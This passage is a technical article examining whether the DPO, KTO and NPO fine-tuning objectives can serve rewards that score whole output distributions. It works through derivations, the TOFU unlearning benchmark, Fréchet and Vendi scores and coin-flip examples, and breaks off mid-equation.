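# Do DPO, KTO and NPO fit rewards that score a whole distribution of outputs?

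## What DPO, KTO and NPO need, and what a distributional reward provides

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) are objectives for fine-tuning generative models using judgements about particular outputs. DPO uses pairs of outputs in which one is judged better than the other. KTO uses single outputs, each marked desirable or undesirable, and NPO uses outputs that the model should stop producing. These judgements are *per-instance labels* because each applies to one output or one pair.

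Some goals cannot be scored one output at a time. Suppose that 60% of the people in a survey answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and that a researcher wants a model to reproduce this split. A single "yes" from the model is neither good nor bad, so the researcher has to tally many answers to see whether the split is right. Similarly, the variety of a batch of images cannot be judged from one image. A *distributional reward* scores a set or distribution of outputs rather than a single output.

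Researchers have responded in four main ways to the mismatch between label-based objectives and rewards that score a whole distribution. Some argue that these objectives do not fit such rewards. A second group scores a set of outputs and builds labels from that score. A third gives each output a number for how much it helped or hurt the set. A fourth uses neither labels nor numbers and fits the model directly to the target distribution. The groups disagree about what the three losses take as input and where their derivations use the label.

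### Sampling, the reference model and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. It generates an output by sampling at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs. Image and audio generators work differently internally, but they also define a distribution and sample from it.

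Fine-tuning changes the probabilities. Let $\pi_\theta$ stand for the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the *reference model*, the frozen copy from which training starts. The usual measure of how far the first has moved from the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

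The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the reference model outputs yes and no equally often and the trained model outputs yes 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37.

Before DPO, the standard way to train on human judgements was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting:

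$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by stopping the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

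The KL term in this objective depends on the whole distribution of outputs, but it always pulls the policy towards the reference model. Anything else the designer wants has to go into $r(x,y)$, which scores a single output.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model and the reinforcement learning are both unnecessary if one solves the problem above on paper first. Fix a prompt, flip the sign of the objective and divide by $\beta$. The task becomes to minimise

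$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. It does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, so the optimum is $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$, which makes the KL term zero. The optimal model is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal model gives the better answer a probability of 73% with $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$.

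The next step is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right, computed for the model being trained, is the *implicit reward*. An output has a high implicit reward if the model being trained is more likely to produce it than the reference model is.

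This inversion shows that any distribution that gives every output some probability is the optimum for some reward, so a 60/40 split is achievable in principle. With a 50/50 reference model, the survey's split is the optimum for a reward of $\beta\log 1.2$ for yes and $\beta\log 0.8$ for no. But writing down this reward requires the target probabilities, and the label "yes is better than no" does not contain them.

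To connect rewards to labels, DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of choices between two options. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, and a lead of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs and cancels. Substituting the implicit rewards of $\pi_\theta$, and choosing the model that makes the recorded choices most probable, gives the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the preferred ("winning") output and $y_l$ for the other:

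$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$. The step is close to its maximum size when the implicit rewards strongly favour $y_l$, and close to zero when they strongly favour $y_w$. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Even with the weighting, the loss can always be reduced further if every pair agrees, so a dataset in which yes always beats no keeps pushing the model towards saying only yes.

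### Where the derivation needs a fixed reward

All of this treats $r(x,y)$ as a property of the prompt and the output. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit, stating that the reward and the reference model are fixed in DPO's optimisation problem and only $\pi_\theta$ varies.

Suppose instead that the reward of an output depends on what else the model produces. For example, an extra "yes" may be good if the model says yes too rarely but bad if it says yes too often. Then $Z(x)$ changes with $\pi_\theta$, so we can no longer ignore the $\log Z(x)$ term during the minimisation. The formula for $\pi^*$ is no longer a solution, because the model appears on both sides of it. The closest substitute for $r(x,y)$ is the *first variation*, the rate at which a distributional reward changes as one output becomes slightly more probable, but this rate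 changes with the model.

The data collection relies on the same assumption. In the standard recipe, the reference model generates the pairs, annotators label them once, and the dataset stays fixed throughout training. That is reasonable if the meaning of "better" doesn't change during training.

The derivation's closed-form solution also requires a model that can represent any distribution. This second assumption has nothing to do with distributional goals, but it is easy to confuse with the first. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when it fails. In the paper's example, three possible responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Most of the comparisons in the data are between the first response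 and the third. DPO fits them by making the first response more likely, so the model ends up favouring the second-best response over the best, and its average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited, noise-free preference data and an ordinary fixed reward, so a failure of DPO in an experiment is not by itself evidence about distributional rewards.

DPO was designed to select the desired behaviour from everything a model could do. Rafailov and colleagues introduce it with the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. They write that a good assistant should know about the misconception but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. A researcher simulating a survey, however, wants the model to give the mistaken answer half the time, because half the people do.

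### KTO: no pairs, but still a label

Preference pairs are expensive to collect. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output is much cheaper, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that needs nothing more. They took its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes: as gains or losses relative to a reference point, with losses typically weighing more. For each output, let

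$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, and the reference point. The value of the output is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

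and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. Training lifts desirable outputs above the reference point and pushes undesirable ones below it. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so outputs that are already far from the reference point have little influence.

The separate weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let KTO work with unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight on desirable outputs is between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U=1$ and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. Using weights like these, they could discard up to 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and still do better than DPO. KTO's advantage does not seem to depend on its training data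 coming from preference pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with DPO scored 40.0, one trained with KTO on the same data scored 53.5, and one trained with KTO on only one output from each pair scored 50.0.

The reference point $z_0$ gives KTO little information about the model's whole distribution, even though it is an average over that distribution. Sampling from the model during training is slow, so in practice KTO estimates $z_0$ by matching each prompt in a small batch with an output that belongs to another prompt, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative result with zero. All the examples in the batch share the estimate, and no gradient flows through it. The estimate shifts the point at which the sigmoid flattens, but it doesn't show whether the model outputs "yes" too often.

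KTO still needs a label for each output. If the available feedback is a rating, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling outputs above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable. This works because each rating already belongs to one output. In a typical application, *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment*, Vo, Nguyen and Ha (2026) trained a translation model on 2,362 pages of historical Vietnamese manuscripts and held out another 591 for validation. The preferred output for each page was a translation that a person had checked, and the rejected outputs were variants that the researchers had deliberately weakened, for example by deleting or mistranslating something. They used the same records as pairs for DPO and as single labelled outputs for KTO. The two methods scored similarly, at 0.654 and 0.646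 respectively, on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with the reference translation. Labels arise naturally in such cases because anyone who can read the manuscript can tell which translation is better without knowing what else the model produces.

### NPO: only the outputs to remove

NPO comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data, for instance because the data is private or copyrighted. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen this data, called the *forget set*. Training a new model from scratch on the remaining data, the *retain set*, would achieve this by definition, but it is usually too expensive for large models.

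A cheap alternative is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on its data; gradient ascent raises the error on the forget set. It is unstable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it soon ruins the model's other abilities and leaves it producing gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy was to treat each item in the forget set as the losing half of a DPO pair with no winner. Deleting the $y_w$ term from the DPO loss, and adjusting the constant in front, gives

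$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right)\right].$$

The loss falls as the model becomes less likely to give the forgotten answer. As *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out, nobody has to specify what the model should answer instead.

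Gradient ascent is the limit of this loss as $\beta$ goes to zero. Write $u$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. For small $\beta$,

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+u^\beta)\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log u,$$

and the first term on the right is a constant, so training lowers $\log u$, which is what gradient ascent does. For larger $\beta$ the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2u^\beta/(1+u^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start, when $u=1$, and shrinks as the answer fades. Once the model is a hundred times less likely than the reference model to give an answer, the weight is 0.77 if $\beta=0.1$ and only 0.02 if $\beta=1$. NPO therefore eases off on answers that are already gone, while gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength. In a simplified setting, logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from the starting model in proportion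 to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm.

### A per-instance loss with a population test

The goal of unlearning is to match another model, and the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used scores exactly that. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and fine-tuned models on the result. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. For each question $q$ in the forget set, the evaluation computes a truth ratio:

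$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average over wrong answers }\hat a\text{ of }P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the wrong answers are five altered versions of it, and the exponents adjust for length. A low ratio means the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The evaluator computes the ratio on every question for both the unlearned model and a model trained only on the retain set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two groups of ratios by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The p-value of the test is the *forget quality*. A high value means the test found little evidence of a difference between the two models.

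Maini and colleagues considered tests that compare means or medians but rejected them because they miss differences in the shape of the distributions. Forget quality is therefore a score for a population of questions, not of outputs sampled for one prompt, and it can't be assigned to any single answer. A model can have an ordinary truth ratio on every question and still fail because the ratios together have the wrong spread.

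NPO did well on it. Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with other methods, including DPO and KTO, and counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the forget set covered 5% of the authors, only methods based on NPO reached that level. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set reached it while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With suitable weights on the two terms, this combination passed the threshold even when the forget set was 50% or 90% of the data. So a loss built from per-instance labels can substantially change a population score.

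Two results limit this conclusion. Under gradient ascent, forget quality rose for a while and then collapsed, even though the forgotten answers were still becoming less likely, as intended. Forget quality also improved as the weight on the retain set increased from 0 to 2, but dropped again at 5. The label gives only the direction in which to push each answer, not the distance, and a distribution can be wrong in either direction. NPO plausibly stays near the target because its weight fades and the retain term helps keep it there. Unlearning is also an easier case because the direction is known in advance, since a model that never saw the invented authors would be less likely to give the true answers about them. In the survey, the right direction for "yes" need not be known in advance.

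A forget-quality p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference, and the test has just 40 questions when the model forgets 1% of the authors. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also depends heavily on whether the evaluator uses the original answers or paraphrases. Papers still use the measure, for example *TULIP* (2026), which unlearns at different layers of the model for different inputs.

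### What makes a reward distributional

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for fine-tuning music generators, defines a distributional reward as a function $R:\mathcal{P}\to\mathbb{R}$ that assigns one number to a whole distribution, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions over outputs. This definition covers all the cases of interest. Training aims to maximise $R(\pi_\theta)$. In practice, the score is computed from a finite set of samples, and $R$ need not be differentiable.

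The familiar kind of reward is a special case, in which $R$ is an average:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$$

Labels exist here because moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from output $b$ to output $a$ changes the score by $\varepsilon\,(r(a)-r(b))$, however the model distributes the rest of its probability. If $a$ is better than $b$ for one model, it is better for every model, so annotators can record the preference once and DPO can use it throughout training. Similarly, a threshold on $r$ gives KTO its two classes.

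We can test whether a reward is an average over single outputs by mixing two models, with a fair coin flip deciding which one answers each time. If the reward is an average, the mixture's score is exactly halfway between the two models' scores. If the mixture scores better than both models, no assignment of rewards to single outputs can reproduce the score.

**Distance to a survey's answers.** Let $q$ be the survey's distribution and let the score be minus the squared distance to it, $-\sum_y(\pi(y)-q(y))^2$. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses this distance as the training target for models that should sample from a given distribution; it is a case of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions based on average similarities. With $q$ at 60% yes and 40% no, a model that always says yes scores $-0.32$ and one that always says no scores $-0.72$. The coin-flip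 mixture scores $-0.02$, far better than either. Multiplying out the square shows where the trouble sits:

$$-\sum_y(\pi(y)-q(y))^2=\underbrace{\sum_y\pi(y)\,2q(y)}_{\text{an average}}-\underbrace{\sum_y\pi(y)^2}_{\text{not an average}}-\sum_y q(y)^2$$

The first term is an average, with a reward of 1.2 for yes and 0.8 for no. If it were the whole score, the best model would always say yes. The second term, the probability that two independent answers from the model agree, keeps the best model at 60% yes. Estimating this probability requires at least two answers.

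**Fréchet distance.** This is a standard score for image generators, where its name is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID); *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. The audio version is FAD. A separate network turns every generated sample and every reference sample into a vector of numbers, an embedding. The score then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two collections:

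$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With one-dimensional embeddings this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Let the reference samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model whose outputs all sit at $-1$ is at distance 2, and so is a model whose outputs all sit at $+1$. Mix the two half and half and the distance is exactly 0. (The mixture still produces only two different outputs, which shows that a perfect Fréchet score is compatible with very little variety.)

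**Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure diversity without any reference samples. The user chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items, and computes the matrix $K$ of similarities between all $n$ items in a sample. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

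One can read the result as the effective number of different items. It is $n$ when all $n$ items are completely dissimilar and 1 when they are all the same. A sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, with no similarity between the two kinds, scores about 1.4, and a 50/50 sample scores 2. Adding a square to the first sample raises its score, but adding one to a sample of 10 diamonds and 90 squares would lower it. A single output always scores 1, so scoring outputs one at a time gives no information.

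**Best-of-$k$ success.** In mathematics and programming, a user may draw $k$ answers and need only one to be right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success, known as pass@$k$, is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average success rate, 50%, as a model that always solves one and never the other. With four tries, the first model averages about 94% and the second stays at 50%.

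Of the four examples, best-of-$k$ causes the least difficulty. A correct answer is still better than an incorrect one under pass@$k$, so right-or-wrong labels still favor the correct answer, but the weight each problem should get changes. Graded scores are harder to handle, because a set's value is the score of its best answer. An answer that scores 0.6 improves a set whose best answer scores 0.5, but adds nothing to a set that already contains a 0.9.

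### GRPO, and the inputs side by side

Much of the work on distributional rewards starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of $G$ outputs, and each output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. The output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, $A_i=R_i-\bar R$, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes because it biases the optimisation. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without this division, and with right-or-wrong rewards, the method maximises the average success rate rather than pass@$k$. GRPO uses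 fresh samples and no stored labels, so it seems suited to scores that change as the model changes, but it needs a separate reward for each output. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the training update is exactly the spread of the rewards within the group, which is zero when they all agree. If the only available score is one number for the whole group, and every output receives it as its reward, each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

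The table lists what each objective takes in for one training item, with a distributional reward in the last row for comparison.

| | One training item | Judgement it needs | Source of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A prompt and two outputs | Which of the two is better | Usually a fixed dataset |
| KTO | A prompt and one output | Desirable or undesirable | Usually a fixed dataset |
| NPO | A prompt and one output | None beyond membership of the forget set | The data to be forgotten |
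| GRPO | A prompt and a group of outputs | A numerical reward for each output | Fresh samples from the model |
| Distributional reward | A set of outputs, for one prompt or many | One number for the whole set | Any set, but the score describes the current model only if the samples are fresh |

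## The case that no label belongs to a single output

Suppose a model simulating coin flips outputs heads 90% of the time, and the goal is 70%. The squared distance from the survey example gives the model a score of $R=-2(p-0.7)^2$, where $p$ is its probability of heads. Making heads slightly rarer raises the score when $p$ is 90% but lowers it when $p$ is 50%, so whether heads is a good output depends on $p$.

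Each toss can be labeled by scoring it by itself, but the label is useless. A single head is a sample with 100% heads and scores $-0.18$, while a single tail scores $-0.98$. An annotator who followed these scores would always mark heads as better, and a model that already produces heads too often would learn to produce only heads.

The main argument against using DPO, KTO and NPO for distributional rewards is that a single output can't be labelled good or bad until someone specifies what else the model produces. Bai and colleagues met this problem when sorting generated music into two halves. A threshold can split clips that have individual scores, but splitting by Fréchet distance is harder because it scores a whole set of clips. They therefore built the halves by greedily swapping clips between them.

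The coin figures below are calculations from the published formulas, not experimental results.

### An equation with the answer on both sides

Let $g_\pi(y)$ be the first variation of $R$ at the model $\pi$. Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from output $b$ to output $a$ changes the score by about $\varepsilon\,(g_\pi(a)-g_\pi(b))$. For an average reward, $g_\pi(y)$ is just $r(y)$, whatever the model. For the coin,

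$$g_\pi(\text{heads})-g_\pi(\text{tails})=4(0.7-p),$$

which is $-0.8$ at 90% heads, zero at the target and $+0.8$ at 50%.

Now add the usual penalty and maximise $R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the best model $\pi^*$, no small transfer of probability can improve the total, so for every pair of outputs the gain in score must equal the cost in KL:

$$g_{\pi^*}(a)-g_{\pi^*}(b)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

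Solving for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z(\pi^*)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g_{\pi^*}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This looks like the solution behind DPO, with $g_{\pi^*}$ in place of $r$, but $\pi^*$ appears on both sides. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit fixed-point condition in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. If $R$ is concave, as it is for the coin, exactly one distribution satisfies the condition under standard regularity conditions. The formula can't be evaluated directly, so to train image models, they compute the first variation at the current model instead of at $\pi^*$.

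DPO's inversion still holds, but in a weaker form. The implicit reward of the optimal model still equals $g_{\pi^*}$ up to a constant, so DPO would recover $\pi^*$ from Bradley-Terry labels generated from $g_{\pi^*}$. But those labels have to be drawn as if the model were already $\pi^*$. For the coin with $\beta=0.1$, $\pi^*$ lands heads 73% of the time, and an annotator looking at $\pi^*$ should prefer tails in 53% of comparisons. An annotator looking at the starting model would prefer tails in 69% of them, and DPO trained to its optimum on those labels produces a model that lands heads 0.3% of the time.

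Dropping the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into a number for each output, does not by itself allow for a distributional reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, criticise DPO for relying on this substitution and propose objectives stated directly in terms of pairwise preferences. One of these, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that the model's output beats an output drawn from some comparison distribution, again minus a KL penalty. If the comparison distribution is fixed, every output still has a fixed average win rate against it, and the objective is an average of these win rates.

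The harm from a fixed label depends on the reward. *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) lists several goals in molecular design, image generation and experiment planning that are not simple averages over all outputs. One is entropy, a measure of spread. Its first variation is $-\log\pi(y)$ up to a constant, so an output becomes less valuable as it becomes more common, and the preference between two outputs can reverse. Another is the average reward among the model's worst outputs. Under this goal, the preference between two outputs never reverses, but it disappears if both lie above the current cutoff for "worst". The fixed-point equation applies to both goals, but a fixed label can have the wrong sign only for entropy.

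### The three losses with fixed labels

Suppose annotators look at the starting model, see too many heads, and record that tails beats heads. At that moment they are right. The DPO loss for the coin is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\!\beta}\right),$$

where the 9 is the reference model's odds of heads, 90 to 10. As with any dataset in which every pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as $p$ falls, and the number 0.7 does not occur in it.

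For NPO, heads is the output to remove. Zhang and colleagues state that minimising their loss makes the probability of the forgotten outputs as small as possible. That suits unlearning a fact, but not reducing heads to 70%. For KTO, tails is desirable and heads undesirable, with equal numbers of each and equal weights. The table shows all three losses at $\beta=0.1$. The gradient weight is the factor by which each loss scales its updates, relative to the start of training.

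| | Loss at 90% heads | Loss at 70% (target) | Loss at 1% | Weight at 70% | Weight at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.628 | 0.410 | 93% | 67% |
| NPO | 13.86 | 13.61 | 9.87 | 99% | 78% |
| KTO (weight on heads) | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.418 | almost 100% | 90% |

All three losses have barely changed when the model passes the target, and all three keep pushing it afterwards. NPO's weight drops to half only when heads comes up about once in 65,000 tosses. The weight also understates NPO's push at the target, because it multiplies the gradient of $\log p$, and $\log p$ is more sensitive to the model's log-odds when $p$ is lower. The push on the log-odds is therefore about three times as strong at 70% as at 90%.

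KTO's reference point $z_0$ makes little difference here. It is exactly zero at the start and 0.15 at the target, and KTO multiplies it by $\beta=0.1$, so the sigmoid's input shifts by only 0.015. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the sigmoid's flattening can limit the damage from mislabelled data, but this flattening depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on how close it is to the target.

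Even with a larger $\beta$ of 1, neither loss has a minimum at the target, although the DPO loss has fallen considerably there, to 0.231, and NPO's weight is at 88%.

Stopping training at 70% heads works for a coin, but someone has to measure the distribution to know when to stop, and that measurement supplies the information the labels lack. Stopping early is also only one adjustment, and there may be thousands of outputs whose probabilities each need to change by a different amount. Gradient ascent, the method NPO was meant to replace, often needs early stopping, and Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

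### Labels in the right proportions

A better defence of fixed labels gives up unanimity. If some comparisons favour tails and others favour heads, DPO has a finite optimum. With a share $s$ of the comparisons favouring tails, the optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log 9-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a dataset in which tails wins 53.4% of comparisons leads to 70% heads, so some fixed dataset can produce the right distribution. Finding it requires knowing the target, the reference model's probabilities and $\beta$, and small errors in tails' share of wins change the result a lot. If tails wins 50% of comparisons, the model stays at 90% heads. If tails wins 55%, the model moves to 55% heads, and if tails wins 60%, to about 13% heads.

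The 53.4% isn't anybody's judgement about tails. It is a number chosen so that the loss comes to rest in the right place.

Ethayarajh and colleagues discuss the same property of DPO as a weakness. They show that when people disagree about two outputs, the optimal DPO model can still give the minority's choice the higher probability if the majority is small and the reference model favours the minority's choice. This happens with the coin dataset, where tails wins most comparisons but heads remains more likely. That is a failure if the model is meant to follow the majority, but DPO can reach 70% heads only because of this property.

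The remedy that works for DPO doesn't work for KTO on the same mixed data. When desirable and undesirable outputs have equal weights, the opposing labels partly cancel, but the remaining push is always towards the majority's choice. With tails winning 53.4% of comparisons, KTO's push is much weaker than with unanimous labels, but the model still keeps moving towards all tails.

### What DPO learns from a chosen and a rejected set

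So far each comparison has been a judgement about heads and tails. A constructed label can arise differently. One set of outputs scores higher than another, every output in the first set becomes "chosen", and every output in the second becomes "rejected". Heads can then appear on both sides. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a theorem that covers this case. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen outputs and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that each pair consists of independent draws from the two. Then the model that minimises the DPO loss is

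$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The proof differentiates the loss with respect to the model's probabilities and shows that the derivative is zero at this distribution. It does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it does require the winner and loser to be independent. Ordinary preference pairs violate this requirement, since an output becomes the winner by being compared with that particular loser. Randomly pairing outputs from two prepared sets comes closer to independence.

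Under the theorem, fixed labels work best when $\beta=1$ and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\pi_w$. For example, if the chosen set is tosses from a 70% coin and the rejected set is tosses from the reference model, DPO produces a model that lands heads exactly 70% of the time. No toss is better than any other, and the two sets differ only in their proportion of heads. However, this result requires samples from the target in advance, and it depends on $\beta$. With the same data and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model lands heads about once in 80,000 tosses. Reaching 70% at $\beta=0.1$ would require a chosen set with 88.7% heads, which is close to the reference model's 90%.

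Pan and colleagues also show that DPO acts on such data as though each output had the reward $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$. This is a fixed number for each output, so the earlier argument still applies when labels are built from sets. The labels lead to the optimum of the regularised problem only if this number matches $g_{\pi^*}(y)$ up to a constant, and the usual ways of constructing the labels give no reason to expect a match.

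Suppose, for example, that the model produces two batches of ten tosses and the batch closer to 70% heads is chosen. Over many repetitions, the chosen batches average 85% heads and the rejected ones 95%. Pairing their tosses at random and training with DPO at $\beta=1$ leads to about 73% heads, which is close to the target. With batches of 100 tosses, the chosen and rejected batches are more alike, and training ends at about 86%. With batches of one toss, heads is always chosen over tails, and the model ends at 100% heads. These results differ only because of the batch size, since the target and the score are the same in all three cases.

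Fixed chosen outputs do well in one arrangement, where the rejected outputs are drawn from the current model. Pan and colleagues show that for small $\beta$ this is approximately supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate the chosen outputs) with a mild pull towards the reference model. Their experiments support this. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, models trained this way scored 19.0 and 37.6 on two datasets, and models trained by imitation alone scored 18.7 and 35.8. In the coin example, where "chosen" means only that a toss came from the 70% heads target, the procedure settles at 72.5% heads with $\beta=0.1$. Because the rejected tosses come from the current model, fewer of them are heads as heads becomes rarer, so training pushes heads down less.

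### Redrawing the labels each round

The argument rules out labels collected once, before anyone knows where training will end. It does not rule out labels that keep up with the model. The natural reply is to proceed in rounds: measure the current share of heads, draw new comparisons, train, and repeat. The comparisons can also be graded, so that heads wins with probability $\sigma(4(0.7-p))$. Tails then wins often when heads is far too common and only slightly more than half the time near the target. If each round trains DPO to its optimum from the original reference model, the new share $p'$ satisfies

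$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=2.197+\frac{4(0.7-p)}{\beta},$$

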